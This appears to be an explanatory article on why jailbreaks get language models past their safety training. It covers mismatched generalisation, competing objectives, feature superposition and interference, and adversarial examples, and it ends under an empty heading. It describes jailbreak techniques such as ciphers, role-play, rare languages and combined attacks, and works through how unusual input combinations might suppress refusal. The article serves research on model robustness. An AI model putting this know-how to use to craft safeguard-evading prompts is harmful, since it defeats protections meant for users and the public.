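# Do jailbreaks work by combining concepts that language models rarely see together?

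## What does it mean to say that jailbreaks exploit unusual combinations?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Many look odd because the request is placed inside a piece of fiction, written in cipher, or written half in one language and half in another. One proposed explanation for why jailbreaks work is that a model's internal representations suit concepts that ordinarily occur together, and jailbreaks combine concepts that ordinarily don't.

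### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers build one. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network predicts badly. The network comes to represent properties of its input, such as whether a passage is in French, without anyone writing rules for it. Researchers call these properties features. Each layer turns the input into a long list of numbers, its activations, which you can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies in the "French" direction, the more strongly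 the network represents the text as French.

A pretrained network will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. This includes safety training, in which developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. Safety training probably does not replace the network's existing features. Anthropic noted on its Alignment Science blog in 2026 that tools for finding features in a pretrained model typically still work on the same model after later training. But it cautioned that the features current tools can find may be disproportionately those from pretraining.

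Researchers score a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a harmful, on-topic answer. A confused or irrelevant reply does not count, even though the model has not refused. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, success rates have been falling but remain relatively high. Many leading models now resist most well-known methods, but attackers keep finding new ones. A single crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. The report's examples of jailbreaks include requests written in Morse code and in languages that are scarce in training data.

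### Three ways to be unfamiliar

"Unusual" can mean several things here, and arguments about jailbreaks often conflate them. An input may contain a single element that is rare in training data, such as an obsolete shorthand. It may be a novel combination of familiar elements that rarely or never occur together. Or it may be common in pretraining but missing from safety training.

Two subjects can each be common in training data and still rarely appear together, as some invented figures show. Suppose a pretraining collection holds a billion documents, of which one in a thousand covers knitting and one in a thousand covers tax law. That is a million documents for each subject. If the two appeared independently of each other, a thousand documents would cover both. But people who write about tax seldom mention knitting, so the true number might be ten. The pair would then be a hundred times rarer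 than chance predicts, and a hundred thousand times rarer than either subject alone. If a third feature, such as dialogue in rhyming verse, were as common as each subject and independent of both, chance would predict only one document with all three.

The usual measure of this effect is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

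$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The score is zero when a pair of concepts occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when the pair is rarer. Knitting and tax law occur together 1/100 as often as chance predicts, so their score is the natural logarithm of 1/100, or about −4.6. A pair that includes a rare concept doesn't necessarily score low, because the formula divides out how common each concept is.

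Now suppose that safety training uses 100,000 examples in the same proportions. About a hundred would concern knitting and a hundred tax law, but the expected number concerning both is one thousandth of an example, so in practice there would be none. (Real developers choose their safety examples rather than sampling them like this, but the same arithmetic applies.) An input can therefore be out-of-distribution for safety training, meaning unlike the data used in that stage, even if pretraining contained a few cases of it or a great many. Structured data formats are a plausible example of inputs with many cases in pretraining, since they are common on the web, but safety training may include very few of them.

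The cleanest evidence that the rarity of a pair matters, apart from the rarity of its parts, comes from image models. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They took 21,718 words from the captions in its training set and generated pictures that each showed an object for CLIP to name alongside something else. They ranked the pictures by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance, given how common each word is. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the lowest-scoring 5% of pictures than for the highest-scoring 5%. Larger versions of the model narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

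By contrast, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP handled new combinations well. The training data contained every object in each test picture at least once, but never all of them together. CLIP matched captions to these pictures about as well as it did for known combinations, and was only a little worse at matching pictures to captions. The frequency of each individual object in the training data predicted its performance. The two findings may be compatible, since Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, in which the objects plausibly belong together, whereas Qu and Xie sought out odd pairs. Still, a network does not necessarily fail on an input merely because the combination is new, and neither experiment tested refusal.

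### Misreading the input, or never learning to refuse it

The claim that jailbreaks exploit unusual combinations has two versions, which people seldom distinguish. Suppose developers have trained a quiz assistant to refuse requests for the answers, and a user gets them by asking for a knitting pattern that is written in the language of tax law and contains the answers.

In the representation version, the network represents the combination incorrectly. A feature that stands for "this person wants the answers" activates too weakly, or an unrelated feature activates when nothing in the input warrants it. In the coverage version, the network correctly represents that the user wants the answers, but safety training never connected inputs of this sort with refusal, so the model helps, as the rest of its training taught it to do.

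Wilkinson and Anley, writing for the security firm NCC Group, state the representation version most directly in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*. Networks hold more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features' directions overlap and active features add a false signal to the reading of others (interference). Wilkinson and Anley proposed that training teaches a network to compensate for interference only between features that appear together in the data. Interference between features that never appear together causes no errors during training, so the network doesn't learn to correct it. They showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and said that large models might behave differently.

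Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them, has led to much the same idea. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, observed that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. From experiments on toy networks and image classifiers, they concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that networks learn to suppress small false signals, but that this protection works only while the signals' total stays within bounds. The support is thinner for language models. Researchers have used automated search to find nonsense strings that lead a model to comply, and Anthropic suggested that certain of these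 strings exploit "bugs" in the underlying network. This suggestion is similar to the representation version, although a nonsense string is hardly a combination of concepts.

The representation version also faces a difficulty that does not arise for image classifiers. A successful jailbreak produces an on-topic answer. The quiz assistant could not have worked the right answers into a knitting pattern unless some part of the network had represented the request correctly. So, on this version, the network must represent the topic correctly but the harmfulness incorrectly. That is possible if different features represent the two, but it is a narrower claim than "the model is confused by strange input", and supporting it requires evidence from inside the model.

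The coverage version avoids this problem, but its weakness is that it doesn't treat unusual combinations as special. It says a jailbreak can use anything outside safety training, including things that are ordinary in pretraining. Combinations matter mainly because there are so many of them. Developers need concrete examples of a failure before they can train against it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, and no list of examples will cover every combination of familiar elements.

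### The rival explanation

The coverage version comes from mismatched generalisation, one of two failure modes that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023) to explain why safety training fails. Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend to an input but its safety training does not. Pretraining uses more data, and more varied data, than safety training, so the model picks up skills that no safety example covers.

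Their other failure mode, competing objectives, is the main alternative to the explanations above. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. A user can add harmless instructions that the model can't follow if it refuses. The model must then either answer the harmful request or give a reply that the rest of its training strongly discourages. Once it has begun to answer, its training to continue text plausibly makes a sudden reversal less likely. Nothing in such an input has to be rare, and the model can interpret all of it correctly. It has learned to refuse this kind of request, but its other training objectives outweigh the refusal.

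These two failure modes soon became the standard account. In *From LLMs to MLLMs*, a survey of jailbreak research, Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) gave them as the reason jailbreaks succeed. They put role-play under competing objectives, and encodings and little-used languages under mismatched generalisation. This scheme is convenient, but it sorts techniques by what they look like. A role-play prompt can easily contain both conflicting instructions and a strange mixture of genres, so we can't tell from its label which failure mode made it work.

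Wei and colleagues tested their account on three models then in wide use: OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried 30 methods, including a control that passed each request along unchanged. The main test set held 32 harmful requests that the developers had already judged unsafe, half from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's data. To check that the results were not specific to those requests, Wei and colleagues ran the three strongest methods on a second set of 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated. This set included only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined when asked plainly, and the researchers did not look at it until they had collected their data.

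The researchers labelled the replies by hand. A reply counted as good if the model refused, bad if it gave an on-topic answer to the harmful request, and unclear otherwise, for instance when the model had not understood. The attack success rate is the share of bad replies. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the rate measures how often refusal failed but gives little information about how useful the answers were. For some methods, they also tested a variant that changed the part thought to make the method work. Success dropped, which is decent evidence that this part mattered.

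All three models are now out of date, and the rates are from 2023. A more lasting limit is that Wei and colleagues could see neither the training data nor the models' internal activations, so their confirmation was indirect, as they acknowledged. They showed that inputs expected to fall outside safety training often got past the models' safeguards, but they could not check whether those inputs were actually absent from the training or whether the models had detected the harm.

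### Four predictions

If unusual combinations are what make jailbreaks work, a combination should succeed more often than its parts predict. If one technique succeeds on 20% of requests and another independently succeeds on 30%, an attacker who tried them in turn would succeed on 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. A joint prompt that reached 70% would need another explanation. Wei and colleagues thought that combinations of simple attacks might be the hardest to defend against, since there are so many. But a success rate above 44% would not by itself prove that rarity is responsible. Two ordinary pressures that each remove 60% of a model's margin for refusing would always fail separately but always succeed together. A better test would hold the strength of the individual techniques fixed and vary how rare their pairing is.

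The representation version predicts that the signal of harm inside the model weakens during a successful jailbreak. This prediction is the one most likely to distinguish between the explanations. If the features that normally respond to a harmful request stay strong, the network has represented the input correctly, and either a gap in safety training's coverage or competing objectives must explain the missing refusal. A weak signal is harder to interpret, because safety training may itself have sharpened the signal, in which case a gap in coverage could weaken it too.

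Both versions of the claim imply that rewriting the input in a common form should restore refusal. For example, the assistant should decline the quiz request when it is written in plain English. The competing-objectives explanation implies this only if the rewriting also removes the instructions that conflict with refusing. Most rewriting will both change the form and remove those instructions, so an informative experiment has to change the unfamiliar form and keep the instructions, or remove the instructions and keep the form.

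Finally, training on more combinations should reduce the problem, even for combinations left out of the training. The competing objectives explanation gives less reason to expect this, because Wei and colleagues traced that failure to what developers train the model to do, which more data would not change. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an analysis of 32 attack papers spanning two years, offers some early support for the prediction. It found that later jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones, and that training on varied combinations of those skills made models substantially more robust to attacks left out of the training. Results from image models are mixed. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP on photographs with an unrelated object pasted in, the accuracy gap on new pictures of that type fell from 10 points to 1, but the extra training made almost no difference on their other set of unusual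 pairs, which were generated pictures.

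## How could an unfamiliar combination mislead a neural network?

The representation version of the claim requires that a network that handles two topics correctly on their own, for example knitting and tax law, goes wrong when they appear together. Superposition could cause this. The arithmetic is simple, and researchers have produced the effect in small networks and found signs of it in image classifiers, but the evidence for language models is much weaker.

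### Reading one feature among many

Most work on superposition builds on *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which starts from geometry. A layer that holds *m* numbers has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *m*. Superposition is therefore possible if the network can tolerate small overlaps. It works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because an absent feature causes no interference. Language models are likely to use superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3 8B chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of more than 128,000 using only 4,096 numbers.

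Suppose that feature *i* is active with strength $a_i$ and has the direction $v_i$, an arrow of length one. The layer's activations are the sum of these arrows, each scaled by its strength:

$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

A later part of the network reads feature *j* by measuring how far *h* extends along $v_j$, which is the dot product of the two:

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

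The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is interference. The overlap between two features, $v_i\cdot v_j$, is the cosine of the angle between their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. So each active feature adds its strength, multiplied by the overlap, to the reading of every other feature.

Networks can remove small amounts of interference. Many use a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, together with a negative bias, a constant subtracted beforehand. Together they set a detection threshold, and any signal below it becomes zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the case where two features share a single dimension. With a ReLU, the network can recover both almost perfectly if they are sparse enough, whereas the best linear readout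 leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. The threshold makes superposition usable, and interference causes a false detection only if it exceeds that threshold.

### An error that a single combination triggers

Take a layer with just two dimensions and three features. "Knitting" lies at 0 degrees, "tax law" at 100 degrees and "sailing" in between, at 50 degrees. Each feature is either absent or active with strength 1, and the network counts a feature as present if its reading is at least 0.8. The cosine of 50 degrees is 0.64, and the cosine of 100 degrees is −0.17. The readings for every possible input are then:

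| Present in the input | Knitting reads | Sailing reads | Tax law reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| knitting | 1.00 | 0.64 | −0.17 |
| tax law | −0.17 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| sailing | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| knitting and sailing | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.47 |
| tax law and sailing | 0.47 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| all three | 1.47 | 2.29 | 1.47 |
| knitting and tax law | 0.83 | **1.29** | 0.83 |

The network gets seven of the eight inputs right. In the last row, it correctly detects knitting and tax law, but it also detects sailing, which isn't present. Neither topic could have caused this error alone, since each adds only 0.64 to the reading for sailing. Together they add 1.29, which is more than the reading when sailing is the only topic present.

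A higher threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold that rejected the false reading of 1.29 would also reject genuine sailing at 1.00. The network would have to move the directions instead. But Wilkinson and Anley proposed that if knitting and tax law never occur together in the training data, the error never arises during training, so nothing corrects it.

Suppose the pair did occur in training. The network could then space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, so that every overlap is −0.5. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, it would detect each feature correctly, both alone and in every pair. In a pair, the two present features read 0.5 and the absent one reads −1. But the three directions now sum to zero, so an input with all three topics would read zero on each feature, and the network would miss them all. Training has moved the fault to a different combination, and if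 that combination never occurs in training either, the fault won't show up there.

A combination can mislead a network even if it sometimes appears in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. We can work out what happens when two features on either side of a third are active, assuming each direction has length one and ignoring the bias. The network outputs only 0.19 for each active feature, because their directions nearly oppose each other, but 0.62 for the absent feature between them. Any given pair of features occurs together in about one input in a hundred, and these errors were evidently too rare to outweigh the benefit of storing all five.

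### When the overlaps are small

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so unrelated features can overlap much less than in the example. Suppose each overlap is 0.05, which is typical for two random directions in a space of 400 dimensions. One active feature then hardly affects another, but sixteen active features that all overlap the target by +0.05 together contribute 16 × 0.05 = 0.8, which is enough for a false detection.

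Sixteen features picked at random would almost never do this. The chance that all sixteen overlaps are positive is 1 in 65,536. Usually some would be positive and others negative, and their contributions would mostly cancel. For *n* randomly signed features, the typical size of the sum is 0.05√*n*, which reaches 0.8 only at *n* = 256. Even then, only about one random set in six would push the reading above +0.8.

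More generally, in a layer of *d* dimensions with random directions, a false detection takes about 0.8√*d* aligned features or 0.64*d* randomly signed ones, which is about 52 or 2,600 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. Widening a layer quickly rules out accidental false detections, but it protects much less well against a combination chosen to cause one. The theory that Shi and colleagues review has a similar gap between two ways of recovering active features. If one linear readout must recover every possible combination, the layer's width has to grow almost as the square of the number of active features. A slower procedure, which searches for a small set of features that would account for the activations, needs a width only roughly proportional to that number.

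Even a very strange combination may not mislead a network, which is a problem for the simplest form of the claim about jailbreaks. The combination's overlaps with any particular feature will probably cancel, and they cause a misreading only if they point the same way. People who discover jailbreaks by trial and error know nothing about a model's internal directions, so on this account they must be finding aligned combinations by trying many prompts and keeping the ones that work. This is possible, but it means that most unusual prompts should fail.

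Interference can also hide a feature that is present. If a feature has strength 1 and the threshold is 0.8, five other features with overlaps of −0.05 can lower its reading to 0.75, so the network misses it. This is probably the more relevant error for jailbreaks, since missing the signal that the user wants the answers is enough to make the quiz assistant fail.

### Which features end up overlapping

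So far the directions have been arbitrary. In a trained network, they depend on which features occur together in the data, and this dependence links the mechanism to unusual combinations.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data in which certain features always occurred together and others never did. Given two pairs of features and two dimensions, the networks used perpendicular directions for features that always occurred together and opposite directions for features that never did. As in the worked example, overlapping features can interfere on every input where both are active, so overlap does no harm between features that are never active together.

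In the extreme case, a network can store two features in one dimension, as +1 and −1. It can read either one alone, but if both are present they cancel exactly, and the activations are the same as if neither were there. In a larger experiment, with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set had directions nearly at right angles to one another, so all the significant overlaps were between features in different sets. This is very close to what the representation version needs, because significant interference is confined to unfamiliar combinations.

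Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that overlap between directions can be useful when the data is more realistic. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained a network to compress each record into far fewer numbers and reconstruct it. Words that tend to occur together often ended up with overlapping directions. For example, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which helped with reconstruction because the network had too few numbers to store each word separately. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled.

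The network came to rely on interference from surrounding words to reconstruct "Beatles". When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very poorly. It did much better in real passages, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. When the same context appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false reading.

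The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Elhage and colleagues had reported that correlated features lie side by side when there isn't enough room for right angles, and merge into one when space is tighter still. Prieto and colleagues saw the arrangement change with the space available in a network that stored twelve features whose correlations ran in a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network shared directions among related features. With six to ten, it formed opposed pairs, and with twelve, every feature had its own direction. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large connection strengths, also favoured sharing. A single network can also do both. In one that compressed the 10,000 words into 800 numbers, the 522 most frequent words could be read back without a ReLU, while 4,073 others needed one.

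An unfamiliar combination can mislead a network under either arrangement. If training has kept related features apart, the combination adds interference that ordinary inputs lack. Ordinary inputs contain a lot of helpful interference when related features share directions, and an unfamiliar combination removes that help. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well when an input's correlations differ from those in training. An isolated word can also lose this help, as "Beatles" did.

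Sharing would also push errors towards whatever usually accompanies the features that are present. In the quiz example, knitting vocabulary might raise features that normally go with knitting, perhaps including one for harmless hobbies. This is a guess about language models, extrapolated from a network that only counts words, but it seems a more plausible route to a jailbreak than a chance alignment of fifty unrelated features.

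### Do attacks really use interference?

Elhage and colleagues ran the first test in their small networks, changing each input by up to a tenth of the average input's size in whichever way did the most damage. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They were reluctant to say how far this explained adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve superposition, such as the theory that classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns in their data.

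In 2025 Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment and ran it in both directions. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers, and varied how often each feature was active, from every input to one in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were also more vulnerable. But changing how often features are active also changes the data, so the difference in vulnerability may not be due to superposition alone.

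They then trained the networks on both ordinary and attacked inputs, a procedure called adversarial training. The resulting networks were harder to attack and stored fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis examined one pair of networks closely. In the ordinary network, attacked inputs activated many interfering features at once. In the adversarially trained network, attacks made little difference to the pattern of active features, and the average interference between features was about half as large.

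Gorton and Lewis suspect that vulnerability depends on the arrangement of overlaps between features as well as their number. In their results, more superposition didn't always mean more vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposed pairs, and adversarially trained networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. In the worked example, moving three directions around in the same two dimensions changed which inputs failed, which supports this explanation.

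Stevinson and colleagues went further and predicted what a successful attack should look like. Their network received evidence for several classes, compressed it into a smaller number of dimensions and named the class with the most evidence. Because the correct answer was always a simple sum, they could recompute it after every change and be certain that the attack had fooled the network without making the new answer true. The change that does most to raise class *k* over class *j* is proportional to

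$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes, and $W_e$ holds the weights that turn inputs into activations. If the classes overlap, this change also alters the evidence for other classes, by amounts that depend on their overlaps with *j* and *k*. Stevinson and colleagues compared this change with those found by an automated attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases error fastest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored about zero.

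These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because in a network this simple the formula gives the steepest direction for raising one class over the other whether or not the features overlap, and a method that follows the steepest direction ought to find it. A better test is to remove superposition. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When Stevinson and colleagues held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, the network's accuracy under attack fell steadily.

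They also asked why an attack made for one network often works on another. They trained networks from different random starting points and compared 45 pairs of networks for each type of data. When features occurred independently, the networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the features in pairs raised this to 33%. When a pattern of correlations covered all the features, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

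If jailbreaks work through interference, a prompt that succeeds on one model should succeed fairly often on others trained on similar text. But the coverage version also predicts this if developers tend to leave the same gaps in their safety training, so we can't use evidence of transfer to tell the two apart.

### Larger image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next tested vision transformers, image classifiers with the same general design as a language model. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final classification to force the classes to overlap. One attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the reading for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps between the classes explain these side effects, which make little sense as changes to the picture.

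To check this across many attacks, they compared how the altered pixels affected each class with the effect predicted from the overlaps, leaving out the original class and the target. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. With 100 classes, it was 0.61 when the layer had 20 dimensions and 0.34 when it had 100.

So the attacks followed the overlaps closely when there was a lot of overlap. But the two-dimensional layer also reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures to 59%, from 89% with ten dimensions, so it is a poor model of networks people would deploy. The wider network had little interference, but attacks on it still succeeded, mostly by acting directly on the original and target classes.

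Another experiment removed the inserted layer and strengthened only the weight decay. As the weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that carried most of the variation in the 384-dimensional final layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. An ordinary training choice can evidently crowd features together without anyone intending it.

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Nobody can count the features in a network of this size or adjust its superposition directly, so they could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not the reverse. They applied sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained to varying degrees. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of entries in a large dictionary of directions.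 It should do better when the layer contains less superposition, and it did better on the more robust classifiers.

In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 dictionary entries, while images altered by a strong attack activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. A weaker, one-step attack barely changed that number.

Both results fit the interference account, but both could have other explanations. Adversarial training might simplify a classifier's activations for a reason unrelated to interference, and simpler activations are easier to rebuild. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more entries to describe anything abnormal, whatever made it abnormal. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they used indirect measures and can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

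### A three and a nought that read as a five

All of these attacks alter an input slightly, in ways a person would struggle to notice or describe, whereas a jailbreak is readable text made of recognisable parts. The image-network experiment most like a jailbreak in this respect is the one Wilkinson and Anley ran on a digit classifier they built.

Their network found up to 128 features in each picture of a handwritten digit and then split into two branches. The first branch classified the digit directly from those features. The second compressed the features into two dimensions, approximately recovered them, and then classified the digit in the same way. The second branch was almost as accurate on ordinary test pictures (94.3%, compared with 95.8% for the first), even though nearly 40 features shared its two dimensions.

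When Wilkinson and Anley plotted the features, they found that those for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0, just as sailing lay between the other two concepts in the worked example. So they made a picture by adding the pattern that most strongly activated one feature of a 3 to the pattern that most strongly activated one feature of a 0. The squeezed branch confidently classified the picture as a 5. The direct branch gave no class a strong score, and its highest score was for 3.

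They then drew a blend of the two digits by hand, using only fully black and fully white pixels, and the squeezed branch again classified it as a 5. So a person who understood the layout of the features could make the misleading picture without automated search. Both branches received the same features, so the squeeze must have caused the difference in their outputs. This demonstrates that an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts can activate something absent from the input. However, the demonstration was in two dimensions, where large overlaps are unavoidable, and it used a picture that isn't a proper example of any digit.

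The formula that Wilkinson and Anley give for the general case is too generous. They define the total interference on a target feature *t* as

$$I_t=\sum_{i\neq t}\left|\,a_i\,\frac{v_i\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}\right|$$

and count the attack as successful when this exceeds the strongest activation of any feature. The bars turn every contribution into a positive number before the addition, so contributions that would cancel in the network accumulate in the formula. Take the 256 randomly signed features from before, each with strength 1 and an overlap of 0.05 in size. The formula gives 12.8, while the interference the network would read is typically about 0.8 in one direction or the other. The formula is an upper limit on what interference could do. It doesn't affect the digit result, in which both ingredients really did pull towards 5.

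### The gap between these networks and a chatbot

Wilkinson and Anley also looked for suitable overlaps in a language model. They used Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and compared the directions in a dictionary of about 65,000 features. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. Four features that each overlap with a given feature by 0.25 would together add as much to its reading as the feature itself does at full strength. By that measure, a false detection would take four well-chosen features, compared with about fifty if the directions were random.

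There are three reasons to distrust that figure. A feature's closest neighbours in the dictionary are often related to it in meaning, as Wilkinson and Anley recognise, and related features tend to appear together in ordinary text. The network has had many chances to adapt to those overlaps, so they are weak evidence about strange combinations. The overlaps may also be larger in the dictionary than in the network. According to Shi and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several entries, which would naturally have similar directions. Finally, the comparison used no prompts, so it gives evidence about the geometry of the features but not about how the network behaves.

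Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, intervened in a small working language model, Gemma 2 2B. They inserted a sparse autoencoder halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through its dictionary, and adjusted the model to work with it. In some versions they penalised overlap between dictionary entries. They then replaced one feature with another while the model solved arithmetic problems. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for words beginning with "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624 pages of letters a year.

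These edits disturbed the rest of the model's work less when the entries overlapped less. The penalty didn't reduce the model's accuracy on the problems, which suggests that much of the original overlap was unnecessary, at least for school arithmetic. Miller and colleagues also derived an upper limit on an edit's unintended effect. Under simple assumptions, this limit grows with the average squared overlap and the number of features active at the time. So overlap does seem to let one feature disturb another inside a language model. But the researchers caused the disturbance by editing activations by hand, and they didn't test whether a written prompt could have the same effect or whether that would weaken refusal.

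Combining features is harder with a prompt than with an edit because a language model keeps a separate list of activations for each word or word fragment in its input. The readout formula adds up the features in one such list. If "knitting" appears in the first line of a prompt and "tax" in the fifth, their features start in separate lists and don't interfere. They can only interfere if the attention mechanism, which copies information between positions, brings them into one list in the same layer. Wilkinson and Anley raise this objection to their own proposal. Models learn from ordinary text which features to gather, and it isn't clear how an attacker would get attention to collect features that are never needed together in ordinary text.

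Attention also tends to dilute the features it copies. Many attention heads do this copying in parallel, and each takes a weighted average over positions, with weights that add up to one. If a head splits its weight equally between knitting and tax law, each feature arrives at half strength, and their joint contribution to sailing falls from 1.29 to 0.64, which is below the threshold. Sixteen features with overlaps of 0.05 each, averaged in the same way, would contribute 0.05 in total.

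The objection doesn't rule out interference, because a model has many attention heads and its other weights can amplify what they deliver. The model also has to combine a lot of information about a request before it starts to answer. Broad properties of a passage, such as its genre or tone, may be active at many positions at once, so the model wouldn't need to gather them as it would two separate words. If interference does contribute to jailbreaks, it seems more likely to come from a few of these broad properties than from a list of unrelated topics.

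Jailbreaks also differ from attacks on image classifiers in how much they change the input. The image attacks work within a strict limit, and their success is surprising because they change so little. An attacker can adjust pixels finely enough to raise hundreds of features by a tiny amount each, whereas replacing a word changes many features at once, by amounts the writer can't choose. But someone writing a jailbreak doesn't need to keep the change small and can activate features at full strength over several paragraphs.

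That freedom makes a successful jailbreak harder to interpret. If an invisible change to a picture of a truck makes a classifier label it a car, the classifier has clearly mislabeled the picture. But a user who rewrites a request as a long story with its own characters and instructions has changed its content, so the model may have interpreted every word correctly and responded to what the user added.

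A direct test would need a language model whose training text researchers can inspect. They would pick pairs of features that overlap a third feature by the same amount, with some pairs common in the training text and others absent from it. They would then write ordinary, readable prompts containing each pair and check that both features become active at the same position. If the representation version is right, the absent pairs should raise or lower the third feature by roughly the sum that the readout formula predicts, while the model should have learned to correct for the common pairs. For the test to bear on jailbreaks, refusal would have to depend on the third feature, and the model would have to refuse less often when the interference lowered it.

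## Are adversarial inputs bugs or features?

The interference account treats a misread input as a fault in the network. In an older, rival explanation, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. An attacker can change these patterns without changing the ones people see. If jailbreaks work in a similar way, they exploit cues that helped the model predict correctly in training, and how rarely the combined concepts appear together may matter much less than it seems to.

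### Patterns that people overlook

The word "feature" has two meanings here. In work on superposition, it usually means a direction inside the network. Ilyas and colleagues use it for any function that turns an input into a number, such as one that measures how furry a picture looks, whether or not a network computes it. "Pattern" is a less confusing word for what they mean.

They judge a pattern *f* by how well it predicts a label *y*, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The pattern's values are scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

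$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A pattern that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but fragile. Such a pattern could exist without anybody noticing. Suppose that in pictures of 10,000 pixels, each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than normal if the picture shows a dog and 0.01 darker if it shows a plane, and that each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.1. Guessing the class from a single pixel would be right only 54% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 pixels varies randomly by only 0.001, a tenth of the signal, so a guess based on the average would almost never be wrong. An attacker could completely reverse this pattern by darkening every pixel of a dog picture by 0.02, and a person would still see the same dog.

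Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favor classifiers that rely on a dog's shape over those that rely on its average brightness. On this view, the classifier is vulnerable because it learned its task well, using evidence that people don't use.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

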